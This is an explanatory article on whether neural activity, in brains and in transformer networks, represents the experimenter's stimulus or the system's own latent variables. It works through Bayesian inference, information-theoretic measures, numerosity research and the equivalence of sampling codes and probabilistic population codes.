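# What neural activity represents: the experimenter's stimulus or the system's own latent variable

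## Stimulus, input, latent variable and activity: four things to keep apart

Neuroscientists often study what a neuron represents by changing something that an animal sees or does and recording how the neuron's activity changes. Suppose that a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, fires most when the animal looks at a grating of vertical light and dark stripes. One researcher concludes that the neuron represents orientation, and that strong firing stands for "vertical". A second researcher concludes from the same recording that strong firing stands for the presence of a bar-shaped patch of light at one small place in the image.

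The researchers agree about all the data. Both of their readings predict the strongest response to a vertical grating because a vertical grating, unlike a horizontal one, can put an upright bar of light at the place in question. Other images would distinguish the two readings. If the experimenter slides the vertical grating sideways until a dark stripe falls where a bright one was, the orientation is still vertical but the bright bar is gone. A photograph of a birch wood contains many upright bars but has no assigned orientation.

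Stating this disagreement precisely requires four quantities. The letters below follow Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, who call s the "world state" and o the "observation".

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the grating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Stimulus parameter | A quantity the experimenter sets, measures or labels | The angle of the stripes |
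| o | Input | What the system actually receives | The pattern of light reaching the eye |
| z | Latent variable | An unobserved quantity that the system's own internal model uses to explain or predict its input | Perhaps the intensity of a bar-shaped patch at one place |
| r | Activity | The measured response of neurons or of a network's units | The number of spikes (electrical pulses) the neuron fires in half a second |

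### From the experimenter's setting to the system's input

The stimulus parameter s is usually a single number, while the input o is large. An image of 100 by 100 pixels holds 10,000 numbers, and the angle of the stripes fixes them only once the experimenter has also chosen the width of the stripes, their contrast, their position and the size of the pattern. Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, write this recipe as a function T that turns the chosen number into an image:

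o = T(s) + noise

The noise includes both random specks that an experimenter adds on purpose and imprecision in the sensors, so one value of s can produce many different inputs. The recipe can vary too. An experimenter can tilt a grating, a plaid or a picture of a house by the same angle, and the three images have little else in common. So s is at most a partial description of o. The animal's brain receives light, not s, and has to work out the angle if it matters for what the animal does next.

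What counts as the input depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the retina, the input is light, but for the rest of the brain, it is the signals the retina sends. Haefner and colleagues let the modeller choose the boundary and ask only that the choice be explicit. The boundary is clearer for a language model, whose input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).

### What the system infers

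Many theories of perception start from the idea that sensory input is ambiguous and that the brain interprets it by inferring what probably caused it. To do so the brain needs an internal model: assumptions, built in or learned, about how latent variables produce inputs. In the second researcher's reading of the V1 neuron, the internal model treats any image as a sum of small patches, each present with some intensity:

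o = z₁ × (patch 1) + z₂ × (patch 2) + … + noise

Shivkumar and colleagues use a model of this form, with I for the image and x for the latent variables. The experimenter's account of how the image was produced has one unknown, the angle of the grating, while the brain's account of the same image has as many unknowns as there are patches, and the angle is not one of them.

Some latent variables correspond to real causes, such as the depth of an object, which determines what it hides from view. Others may be convenient constructs with no counterpart outside the system. A set of oriented edges that summarises an image compactly could be one. Haefner and colleagues stress that the brain has only its inputs and its assumptions, and no independent access to the right list of variables. The assumptions need not be correct. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations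 of uncertainty*, point out that the true process may be too complicated for an observer to use, so the observer leaves some variables out or simplifies the probabilities.

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal system would combine its assumptions with an input:

p(z|o) ∝ p(o|z) p(z)

The prior, p(z), is the probability of each value of z before the input arrives. The likelihood, p(o|z), is the probability of this input under the internal model for each value of z. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one (∝ means "proportional to") gives the posterior, p(z|o), which is the probability of each value of z after the system takes the input into account.

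In an invented example, a single latent variable has two values, "patch present" and "patch absent". Bar-shaped patches are rare at any one place, so the prior for "present" is 10%. A faint, blurry streak appears. The model gives an input like this a probability of 0.8 if the patch is present and 0.2 if it is absent, because random specks sometimes look like streaks. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "present" and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "absent". The posterior probability that the patch is present is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If the streak were crisp enough that specks would produce it only one time in a hundred, the posterior would be about 90%. If patches were common, with a prior of 50%, even the faint streak would give 80%.

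The angle of the grating does not appear in this arithmetic. A neuron whose firing rose and fell with the probability of "patch present" would still respond most to gratings near vertical, because those are the gratings that can put a bright upright streak in the right place.

Calculating the posterior exactly would take too long when thousands of latent variables depend on one another, so theories of the brain generally assume that the brain approximates it. They also assume that sensory neurons carry posterior beliefs about the latent variables of a learned internal model. This is a hypothesis, called "posterior coding" in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*. Haefner and colleagues start from a version of it and acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether the brain computes with probabilities at all.

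Activity, r, is a physical quantity that can be measured, such as a spike count, whereas z is a quantity in a model, such as the intensity of a patch. Connecting them takes a further hypothesis about which aspect of the activity matters (membrane voltage, spike timing or spike rate) and how that aspect relates to the posterior. Activity also varies when the stimulus does not, so a neuron will rarely fire the same number of spikes when an animal is shown the same grating twice.

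### Tuning curves, probes and the activity of a transformer

A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against a stimulus parameter, s, that the experimenter chooses. To measure one for the V1 neuron, the experimenter shows gratings at many angles, repeats each angle many times, and averages the spike counts for each angle. This neuron's curve peaks at vertical, and neuroscientists call the neuron "tuned" to orientation.

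A tuning curve can also be viewed geometrically, as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) does, and this view applies to artificial networks too. If we record from 100 neurons at once, the average response to each grating is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space with 100 axes. As the grating's angle changes, the points trace a path. In this view, one neuron's tuning curve is the projection of those points onto that neuron's axis.

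In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, activity already consists of lists of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of such networks, describes the "residual stream", which holds a vector of d numbers for every token at every layer, with d fixed by the network's design. Each layer adds to these vectors using attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. When researchers ask what a transformer represents at some point in a text, r is usually one of these vectors.

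Researchers commonly use probes to study what a network's activity represents. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines probes as small classifiers trained on the frozen internal activations of a larger model, where "frozen" means that the training doesn't change the larger model. For example, a researcher might label sentences by whether the main verb is in the past tense, record the network's vectors for them, and train a probe to predict the labels from the vectors. The simplest kind of probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. This projects the activity onto a direction, much as a tuning curve does, except that the training picks the direction, which need not line up with any single unit.

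In this experiment, the stimulus parameter s is the label (past tense or not), the input o is the tokens, and the activity r is the vector. The latent variable z is whatever hidden quantities the network has learned to use to predict the next token, which may or may not include tense as a grammarian would define it. High probe accuracy still tempts people to conclude that the network represents tense, just as a tuning curve tempts neuroscientists to conclude that a neuron represents the stimulus parameter. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) says that a probe with reasonable accuracy "suggests that the property is encoded within the LLM" (large language model).

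### The question, and why the answer changes what data show

When activity changes with a variable that the experimenter chose (s), it may represent s, or it may represent a latent variable of the system's own (z) that merely varies with s. Haefner and colleagues discuss this distinction in a section headed "What happened to s?" and an accompanying box of examples. Their paper came out of an organised collaboration between proponents of three competing theories of how neurons represent probabilities, who needed a common language before they could compare their evidence. They found that s and z were a recurring source of trouble. They write that s typically has only some correlation with z, and that the two need not agree.

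The distinction is older than that paper. In *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding*, Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues (2020) separated two traditions in brain research. In the "decoding" tradition, researchers take the recorded activity as given and ask what an observer could learn from it about s. In the "encoding" tradition, they start with an internal model and ask how activity could carry the posterior over z. In the first tradition, "likelihood" means p(r|s), the probability of a neural response given the stimulus, while in the second it means p(o|z). Lange and colleagues regard both traditions as legitimate, and attribute some apparently conflicting results to authors not saying which one they were working in.

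The definitions allow z and s to be the same. Walker and colleagues use a noisy grating as their standard example and treat its orientation as the latent variable. This is reasonable when an animal or a person has to report the orientation, because some part of the brain must then estimate it. The claim that a particular population of V1 neurons does so needs separate evidence.

Whether recordings support a theory can depend on what the activity is taken to represent. One of the three theories, neural sampling, holds that the activity of neurons from moment to moment is a series of random draws from the posterior. Haefner and colleagues describe how the responses of orientation-tuned cells in V1 to gratings of different contrast seem to refute this theory if they represent orientation, but are roughly what it predicts if they represent patches of the image. They raise a similar doubt about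 the hippocampus, where place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, but location may be only part of what their activity represents.

Because researchers are free to choose z, defenders of a theory of neural coding that fails a test can always reply that the experimenters picked the wrong one. Haefner and colleagues accept that a failed prediction may mean this. They therefore demand that a single choice of latent variables, internal model and coding scheme account for many kinds of data across different experiments, so that nobody can choose a new z to fit each result.

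Barez and colleagues raise a related worry about artificial networks. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not match any category humans can name, and they note that most interpretability research nevertheless looks for concepts that people readily understand. A label such as "borzoi detector", attached to part of a network, may reflect the choices of the person who attached it. An experimenter can read every number in an artificial network, which no one can do with a brain, but still has to work out which variables those numbers represent.

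## Why tuning to a variable does not show that the variable is represented

Tuning is one of several kinds of evidence that neuroscientists offer when they claim that activity represents something. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts this evidence into four categories. Activity is "sensitive" to a feature if it carries information about the feature, and "specific" to it if little else makes the activity vary. It is "invariant" to other features if changing them makes no difference to the activity while the feature of interest stays the same. It is "functional" if later processes in the brain use it. Pohl and colleagues offer these terms as names for what researchers have already been testing.

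A peaked tuning curve shows that sensitivity is above zero. An example from Pohl and colleagues shows how little follows from that. A participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one, while researchers record brain activity and look for a representation of ripeness. They find activity that is stronger for ripe apples. But ripe apples are often red, so the activity may have more to do with colour.

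### Entropy and mutual information

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance have formulas, which come from information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

The sum is over all the values the variable can take, and the unit is the bit when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

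The conditional entropy, H(x|y), is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, for someone who knows y. Mutual information is the uncertainty that knowing y removes:

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

Mutual information, I(x;y), is the same in both directions, so we learn as much about x from y as about y from x. It is zero only if x and y are statistically independent, and it detects relationships that a correlation coefficient can miss, such as a U-shaped curve. Conditional mutual information, I(x;y|n), measures how much more we learn about x from y when we already know a third variable, n.

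Pohl and colleagues use s and r as before and add n, another feature that the researchers include in the analysis.

- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s). This is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the activity removes.
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r). This is the share of the activity's variability that the feature accounts for.
- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). This is 1 if n tells us nothing more about the activity once we know s, and 0 if n accounts for all the variability that s leaves unexplained.
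- Conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n). This is the sensitivity that remains for someone who already knows n.

Despite the names, these are not the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test, which are rates of correct positive and negative results.

High sensitivity to a feature is a weak reason to say that neural activity represents it. Processing cannot add information about the outside world, so in a simple chain of stages the first stage is at least as sensitive to any feature as the last. With a sophisticated enough decoder (a model that infers a feature from activity), researchers can read an object's category from early visual areas. Activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage, is more specific to category and less affected by details such as the object's orientation.

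### A neuron that copies the colour of apples

Pohl and colleagues describe their apples in words, but invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose that ripeness and colour agree in 80% of apples:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 40% | 10% |
| Unripe | 10% | 40% |

Suppose also that a neuron fires for every red apple and stays silent for every green one, so r is an exact copy of colour. A researcher who hasn't thought about colour tests the neuron for ripeness. It fires for 80% of the ripe apples and 20% of the unripe ones, which looks like tuning. A decoder that guesses "ripe" whenever the neuron fires is right 80% of the time.

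Half the apples are ripe, so H(s) is 1 bit. When the neuron fires, the odds that the apple is ripe are 80 to 20, and when it is silent they are 20 to 80. Either way, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and the sensitivity is 0.28. This describes the same relationship as 80% accuracy. The sensitivity is much lower because random guessing would already give 50% accuracy, and odds of 80 to 20 still leave quite a lot of uncertainty.

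Now the researcher adds colour to the analysis. The neuron fires for every red apple, ripe or unripe, and for no green apple. Once the colour is known, the neuron's firing gives no further information about ripeness, so conditional sensitivity is 0 / 0.72 = 0. Among ripe apples, the neuron's firing still has 0.72 bits of entropy, all of which colour accounts for, so invariance to colour is 1 − 0.72 / 0.72 = 0.

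A different researcher might worry about packaging instead. Half the apples, chosen at random, come in blue bags and the other half in white ones. Bag color is unrelated to ripeness and to the neuron's activity, so controlling for it leaves the sensitivity to ripeness at 0.28, and invariance to packaging is a perfect 1. This researcher could reasonably report a somewhat noisy representation of ripeness that is invariant to packaging.

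| Feature tested | Other feature included | Sensitivity | Specificity | Conditional sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | Colour | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Ripeness | Packaging | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Colour | Ripeness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron and the apples are the same in every row. (The last invariance score is strictly 0/0, because colour leaves none of the neuron's variability unexplained. Pohl and colleagues count a similar case as 1.)

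All of these measures depend on which features the analyst included, and Pohl and colleagues warn that they can mislead when a relevant feature is missing. If the system's own latent variable z is one that nobody thought of, the analysis will not include it, and good scores for the stimulus s cannot rule it out. More data will not help, because measuring a million apples without recording their colour would only give a more precise 0.28.

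A better choice of apples does help. Pohl and colleagues suggest using a variety that can be green even when ripe. If all four combinations of ripeness and colour were equally common, this neuron's sensitivity to ripeness would fall to zero, even in an analysis that ignored colour. But an experimenter has to suspect that the neuron responds to colour before looking for such apples.

Low scores can also mislead. Imagine a neuron that fires only for ripe green apples and unripe red ones, whose colour is deceptive. It fires for 20% of apples whether they are ripe or unripe, and for 20% whether they are red or green. Its tuning curves for ripeness and colour are both flat, and its sensitivity to each is zero. Yet anyone who knows an apple's colour can work out from this neuron whether the apple is ripe, so its conditional sensitivity to ripeness is 1. Pohl and colleagues discuss an abstract version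 of this case and resolve it by adding the combined feature ("colour and ripeness disagree") to the analysis. The neuron then scores perfectly on that feature. Here too, the analysis gives the right answer only after someone has included the right variable.

### Whether the brain uses the activity

Functionality has no such formula because it is a causal notion. Activity might spill over from one brain area into a neighbour that plays no part in the decision to eat. Recordings from the neighbour would still correlate with the apple's ripeness and the participant's choice. To show that the brain uses the activity, researchers ideally change it directly, without changing the stimulus, and observe the effect. In one well-known experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, electrically stimulating neurons that prefer a certain direction of motion made monkeys more likely to report motion in that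 direction.

Even an intervention may not show which variable a neuron represents. Suppose the participant in the apple experiment judges apples by their colour. Stimulating the colour neuron would then make the participant more likely to eat, and a researcher who had tested only ripeness would conclude that the brain uses this neuron to represent ripeness. The stimulation does show that the neuron affects the decision, but there is a separate dispute about whether the brain's use of activity could ever settle what that activity represents.

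### Number in the parietal cortex

Researchers have looked for all four relations in the case of numerosity, the number of items in a set, and still disagree. Many neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, are tuned to number. One might fire most for three dots and less for two or four. Pohl and colleagues cite causal evidence that magnetic stimulation of parietal areas impaired people's processing of number, and that silencing number-sensitive parietal neurons with drugs stopped monkeys from responding to number.

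Recent recordings show tuning to number that does not depend on the format in which the number is shown. Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, trained two monkeys to look at one to five dots, or at an Arabic numeral, and then release a handle that many times. While the monkeys planned their movements, the activity of 85 of the 247 neurons varied with number but not with format. A decoder trained on dot trials identified the number on numeral trials 60% of the time, against 20% by chance.

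"Number" in this task could mean the number on the screen or the number of movements the monkey is about to make, and the two differ only when the monkey makes a mistake. Seidler and colleagues looked at trials where the screen showed one fewer than a neuron's preferred number. Normalised activity averaged 70% when the monkey responded correctly and 102% when it wrongly made one extra movement, which matched the neuron's preferred number. When the screen showed one more than the preferred number, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, and not statistically significant. The activity seems to correspond more to what the monkey is about to do than to what the experimenter displayed. However, a monkey that mistook four dots for five would produce the same pattern. This part of the evidence is also observational, so it does not prove that the neurons cause the mistakes.

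Researchers have long argued over whether tuning to number is invariant to other properties of the display. The number of dots equals their density multiplied by the area of the field that contains them, and also their total surface area divided by their average size. An experimenter who doubles the number of dots must therefore also change at least one quantity in each pair. *Numerosity is topographically mapped in the human parietal cortex* (2013) describes a map of number on the surface of the human brain and calls it robust to changes in low-level features. Pohl and colleagues point out that in a mapping study from the same year, the number that produced the strongest response at a location depended on the size of the items. Harvey, Fracasso and colleagues, in *Topographic representations of object size and relationships with numerosity*, later found parietal responses tuned to object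 size itself. Perhaps these areas represent a mixture of number and size, closer to "how much" than to "how many". In that case, number is the experimenter's s, and the mixture is a better candidate for z.

To reconcile the findings, Pohl and colleagues suggest that the population as a whole may carry number together with related quantities, in a form that lets later processes read out number alone when a task requires it. When number doesn't matter, the activity may represent only the mixture.

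The main evidence for this comes from Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*. They scanned the brains of 20 adults who were viewing arrays of 6, 10 or 17 dots, in every combination with three average dot sizes and two field areas. Participants had to remember the number of dots in some blocks and the average size in others. A classifier could tell the numbers apart from V1 activity with about 62% accuracy in both tasks. In the parietal cortex, accuracy was about 67% when people attended to number and just under 60% when they attended to size.

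A classifier like this might rely on density or total surface, so Castaldi and colleagues also fitted a model that included number, average dot size, field area, total surface and density together. In every region they examined, number explained something about the activity that the other four did not. Its contribution was larger when the task was about number, while the contributions of the other quantities did not change significantly.

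This supports part of the proposed reconciliation, since the task clearly affects how strongly parietal activity reflects number. It gives less support to the idea of a mixture, because number was still detectable when people judged size, and average dot size had no detectable effect in any region under either task.

The experiment also shows how much the choice of features can matter. When Castaldi and colleagues removed density and total surface from the model, number appeared to explain more of the activity in early visual areas, even though the brain data were the same. Some of the apparent effect of number may have been due to density and total surface.

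Their full model still left out aggregate Fourier power, which *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* (Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues, 2022) treats as important. Any image can be rebuilt by adding together striped patterns of different widths and orientations, and aggregate Fourier power is roughly the combined strength of those patterns. For displays of a fixed contrast, it rises steadily with the number of items and barely depends on their size or spacing. V1 neurons respond to contrast at particular widths and orientations, so a V1 signal that grows with Fourier power doesn't require counting.

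Paul and colleagues compared the two explanations using brain scans of people viewing small numbers of dots. Fourier power predicted responses better than number did in early visual areas, while tuning to number predicted them better in later areas, including parts of the parietal cortex. Both differences were statistically reliable but tiny, with a median gap in the share of variance explained of about 0.005 in the early areas and 0.01 in the later ones. Number and Fourier power are so closely correlated that they are hard to separate even when an experimenter considers both. Paul and colleagues also reanalysed published results from two artificial networks, one trained to encode images and one untrained, and found that units whose responses rose with number followed Fourier power more closely than number.

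The number signal that Castaldi and colleagues found in V1 may have been a signal about Fourier power, which was not among their five quantities. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) describes parietal neurons in monkeys that gave graded responses to number, from 2 to 32 items, regardless of the items' size, density or colour. Those controls are sensible, but checking size and density cannot distinguish number from another quantity that also hardly depends on them.

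### Tuned transistors in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists cannot check their interpretations of brain activity against a known answer, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

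Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a curve with a single peak, much like a neuron in a textbook. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors whose curves they published had no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably arose because the screen and the chip's work both change from one stage of a game to the next.

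If that is right, the stage of the game has the same role as colour in the apple example. Including it in the analysis would probably make the tuning to brightness shrink or disappear, while controlling for the pixel's position or for which game was running might not have that effect.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor and that their results may not carry over neatly. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can record or change any part of it.

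They also used that access to test causes, disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 included transistors that only one game needed. These transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two binary digits, that happened to be essential for starting that game and not the others, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

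## Orientation in visual cortex: one set of responses, two correct readings

The claim that V1 represents orientation is older and better supported than most claims about what neurons represent. From 1959 onwards, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, and later monkeys, while showing them bars and edges of light. Many neurons responded strongly to a bar at one angle and hardly at all when the bar was rotated 90 degrees. Some neurons responded only when the bright and dark parts of the pattern fell in particular places, and Hubel and Wiesel named these simple cells. Complex cells kept responding as the pattern moved within a small region, as long as its angle stayed the same.

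In the other reading, which comes from a theory called sparse coding, each neuron stands for the intensity of one small patch of the image. Shivkumar and colleagues argue mathematically that both readings can be correct descriptions of the same activity, although the two seem to conflict.

### An image as a sum of patches

Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding as an explanation of V1 in 1996. Their internal model is the familiar sum of patches plus noise, written here as a probability:

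p(o|z) = N(o; Az, σₘ²)

z is the list of intensities, one for each neuron. Each column of the table A is a small picture, called the projective field of the corresponding neuron. Az is the sum of these pictures, each multiplied by its neuron's intensity. N is the normal distribution, or bell curve, so each pixel of the actual image varies around the corresponding pixel of Az, with variance σₘ² (m for "model").

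"Sparse" describes the prior. For any one image, most of the intensities should be zero or close to it, so a few patches have to do nearly all the work. Olshausen and Field let an algorithm adjust the patches until small numbers of them could reproduce pieces of natural photographs. The resulting patches were small, striped and oriented, and looked much like the patterns that drive V1 neurons. Nobody had given the algorithm any information about orientation. Shivkumar and colleagues regard this resemblance as the main empirical reason to take the model seriously, and they note that a version in which each patch is simply present or absent explains the V1 patterns about as well. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features in language models, grew out of the same idea.)

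A projective field has a fixed orientation, just as a tile in a mosaic has a fixed colour. When a grating at 30° appears, the intensities of many projective fields change, especially those oriented near 30°.

A neuron's projective field is what it contributes when the internal model rebuilds the image, as distinct from its receptive field, the pattern of light that makes it fire. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and two neurons have the projective fields (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the image (1, 0) by the second field pixel by pixel and adding gives an overlap of 0.6, so a neuron that simply measured overlap would respond. But in the sparse coding model the second field's intensity is zero, because the first field alone reproduces the image perfectly. How much a neuron fires therefore depends on which other fields could account for the same light.

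### Sampling codes and probabilistic population codes

Neural sampling is one way to connect the posterior over z to neural firing. In a sampling code, each short window of activity is one random draw from the posterior, so if a patch has an 80% posterior probability of being present, its neuron will be active in about 80% of the windows. Haefner and colleagues explain that most versions pair each neuron with one latent variable, although a latent variable could also correspond to a weighted sum of several neurons' activity.

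Probabilistic population codes, which Wei Ji Ma and colleagues introduced in 2006, work differently. Here the activity of the whole population sets the shape of a probability distribution, according to the formula:

p(s|r) ∝ g(s) exp(h(s)·r)

For each possible value of s, h(s) is a list of weights, one per neuron. To compute h(s)·r, we multiply each neuron's activity by its weight and add the results. The function g(s) doesn't depend on the activity. Taking logarithms removes the exponential, so each additional spike from a neuron adds a fixed amount to the log probability of each value of s.

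This makes it easy to combine evidence. To combine two independent clues about orientation, the brain has to multiply probabilities, which is the same as adding their logarithms, so downstream neurons only need to add up spikes. Other calculations are harder. To ignore an irrelevant variable properly, the brain has to average over its possible values, which takes nonlinear operations such as dividing one neuron's activity by the activity of its neighbours.

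Researchers have usually treated sampling and population codes as competing theories. Sampling models have mostly started from an internal model of natural images, while work on population codes has concentrated on the variables in laboratory tasks, such as the orientation of a grating or the direction of moving dots. So the two groups have often been studying different variables, the internal model's latent variable z and the experimenter's stimulus s.

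### How samples of patches become a code for orientation

Shivkumar and colleagues start with a model in which the brain responds to an image o by sampling, so that over t time windows the neural population produces t samples from p(z|o). An outside observer records the samples and wants to infer s, the quantity the experimenter varied. The observer knows how the experimenter made the images and knows the projective fields.

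How probable are these samples, given a particular image? By Bayes' rule, the probability of one sample is p(o|z)p(z) / p(o). If the samples are independent, their probabilities multiply. Each sample contributes a bell curve centred on the image that it would rebuild, and the product of t such curves is a narrower bell curve centred on their average:

p(samples|o) ∝ N(o; A r̄, σₘ²/t) / p(o)ᵗ

Here r̄ is the population's average activity, and A r̄ is the image reconstructed from that average. The ∝ sign means we have left out factors that depend on the samples but not on the image.

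The observer then brings in the experimenter's recipe, the picture T(s) plus noise:

p(o|s) = N(o; T(s), σₑ²)

The variance σₑ² (e for "experiment") belongs to the experimenter's account of the image, whereas σₘ² belongs to the brain's. The observer averages over all the noisy images that one value of s can produce:

p(samples|s) = ∫ p(samples|o) p(o|s) do

This integral is awkward because p(o)ᵗ depends on the brain's entire internal model. Shivkumar and colleagues get rid of it by assuming a very large number of samples. As t grows, σₘ²/t shrinks towards zero, and they treat A r̄ as the only image that matters. The awkward factor then has a single value, which is the same for every s and so drops out. One more application of Bayes' rule gives:

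p(s|r̄) ∝ p(s) exp(−|T(s) − A r̄|² / 2σₑ²)

The observer compares the rebuilt image with each picture the experimenter might have shown, and gives a higher probability to the values of s whose pictures match it more closely.

Multiplying out the square produces three terms: |T(s)|², −2T(s)·A r̄ and |A r̄|². The last is the same for every s, so it drops out too. The rest can be rearranged as:

p(s|r̄) ∝ g(s) exp(h(s)·r̄)

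g(s) = p(s) exp(−|T(s)|² / 2σₑ²)

h(s) = T(s)ᵀA / σₑ²

This is the formula for a probabilistic population code. The expression T(s)ᵀA measures how much the experimenter's picture overlaps with each projective field. A neuron is informative about s to the extent that this overlap changes with s.

The result holds only in the limit of many samples. In simulations by Shivkumar and colleagues, posteriors based on few samples were broad and varied from run to run, but the runs converged as the number of samples grew. Real neural activity in one time window probably resembles activity in the next, which violates the assumption that samples are independent. This doesn't matter in the limit, because the observer could keep only widely spaced samples.

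The formula also requires the rebuilt image to be close to the real one. The sparse prior pulls intensities towards zero, so if the internal model attributes much of the image to noise, the average reconstruction will be a faded copy. For example, if the prior were a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, and σₘ² were also 1, a true intensity of 1 would produce average activity of only 0.5. An ideal observer would have to correct for this fading, and simple rescaling may not be enough. The formula is therefore most accurate when σₘ² is small and there are enough patches to reproduce the image.

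### The same activity read as orientation and as contrast

In an invented example with two pixels and two neurons, the projective fields are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each latent variable is the brightness of the corresponding pixel. We measure brightness relative to mid-grey and activity relative to a resting rate, so both can be negative. After many samples, the average activity is (0.8, 0.6). With these projective fields, the rebuilt image is also (0.8, 0.6).

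Suppose the experimenter was studying orientation and made the images with the recipe T(θ) = (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). The angle is doubled because a grating looks the same after half a turn. Every picture in this set has |T(θ)|² = 1, so if all orientations were equally common, g(θ) is constant and can be ignored. What remains is:

h(θ)·r̄ = (0.8 cos 2θ + 0.6 sin 2θ) / σₑ²

This expression is largest when 2θ is about 36.9°, so the most probable orientation is about 18.4°. If σₑ² is 0.1, the expression equals 10 at the peak, 8 at 0° and 6 at 45°. Probability is proportional to the exponential of the expression, so 18.4° is about 7 times as probable as 0° and 55 times as probable as 45°.

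A second experimenter was studying contrast and made the images with the recipe T(c) = c(1, 1)/√2. Now |T(c)|² = c², so g(c) matters. If all contrasts were equally common beforehand, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant:

(0.99c − c²/2) / σₑ²

The expression peaks at c = (0.8 + 0.6)/√2 ≈ 0.99, so the second experimenter reads a contrast of 0.99 from the activity that the first experimenter read as an orientation of 18.4°.

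Other recipes give other readings. The table includes the difference between the pixels, and a "morph" that gradually turns the picture (1, 0) into (0, 1).

| Experimenter's variable | Recipe | Best estimate | Picture for that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) | 18.4° | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Contrast | c(1, 1)/√2 | 0.99 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Difference | d(1, −1)/√2 | 0.14 | (0.1, −0.1) |
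| Morph | (1 − u, u) | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4) |

The internal model contains only the brightness of each pixel, so it includes none of these variables. Yet the first neuron would have an orientation tuning curve that peaks at 0°, and the second would have one that peaks at 45°. An experimenter who used only the first recipe could reasonably label them a 0° cell and a 45° cell.

The last column shows a weakness of this kind of decoding. The difference decoder returns the picture (0.1, −0.1), which looks nothing like the rebuilt image. The formula only compares the pictures in the experimenter's set with one another, so it produces an estimate even when none of them fits.

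With real images, the decoder's posterior over s can also have two peaks. Each possible image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel. In the two-pixel example, the orientation pictures form a circle in this space and the contrast pictures form a straight line. Rotating a real grating traces a much more tangled path, and the posterior has two peaks when the rebuilt image lies close to two separate stretches of it. Shivkumar and colleagues expect this to be more of a problem when the internal model has too few patches to reproduce the images, as it may for the combined input of both eyes.

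### What changes when the experimenter changes the images

The decoding weights, h(s), depend on the experimenter's images, T(s), so decoding orientation and decoding contrast require different weights. In the example, the orientation decoder gives the first neuron a weight of 10 at 0°, zero at 45° and −10 at 90°. The contrast decoder gives both neurons the same weight, which increases steadily with c.

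Changing the pictures can change the decoder's weights even when s is still called orientation. Suppose the first experimenter swaps light and dark in every picture. The picture for 18.4° becomes (−0.8, −0.6), and so does the average activity. The original decoder now gives 108.4°, which is off by 90°, while a decoder built for the new pictures gives the correct answer. Shivkumar and colleagues make the same point about realistic stimuli: the weights for orientation differ between gratings of different sizes or stripe widths, plaids, and rotated pictures of houses. A brain area that judges orientation from V1's output would need to learn new weights for each of these tasks. Shivkumar and colleagues compare this to the machine-learning practice of fitting a new readout to an already trained network for every new task.

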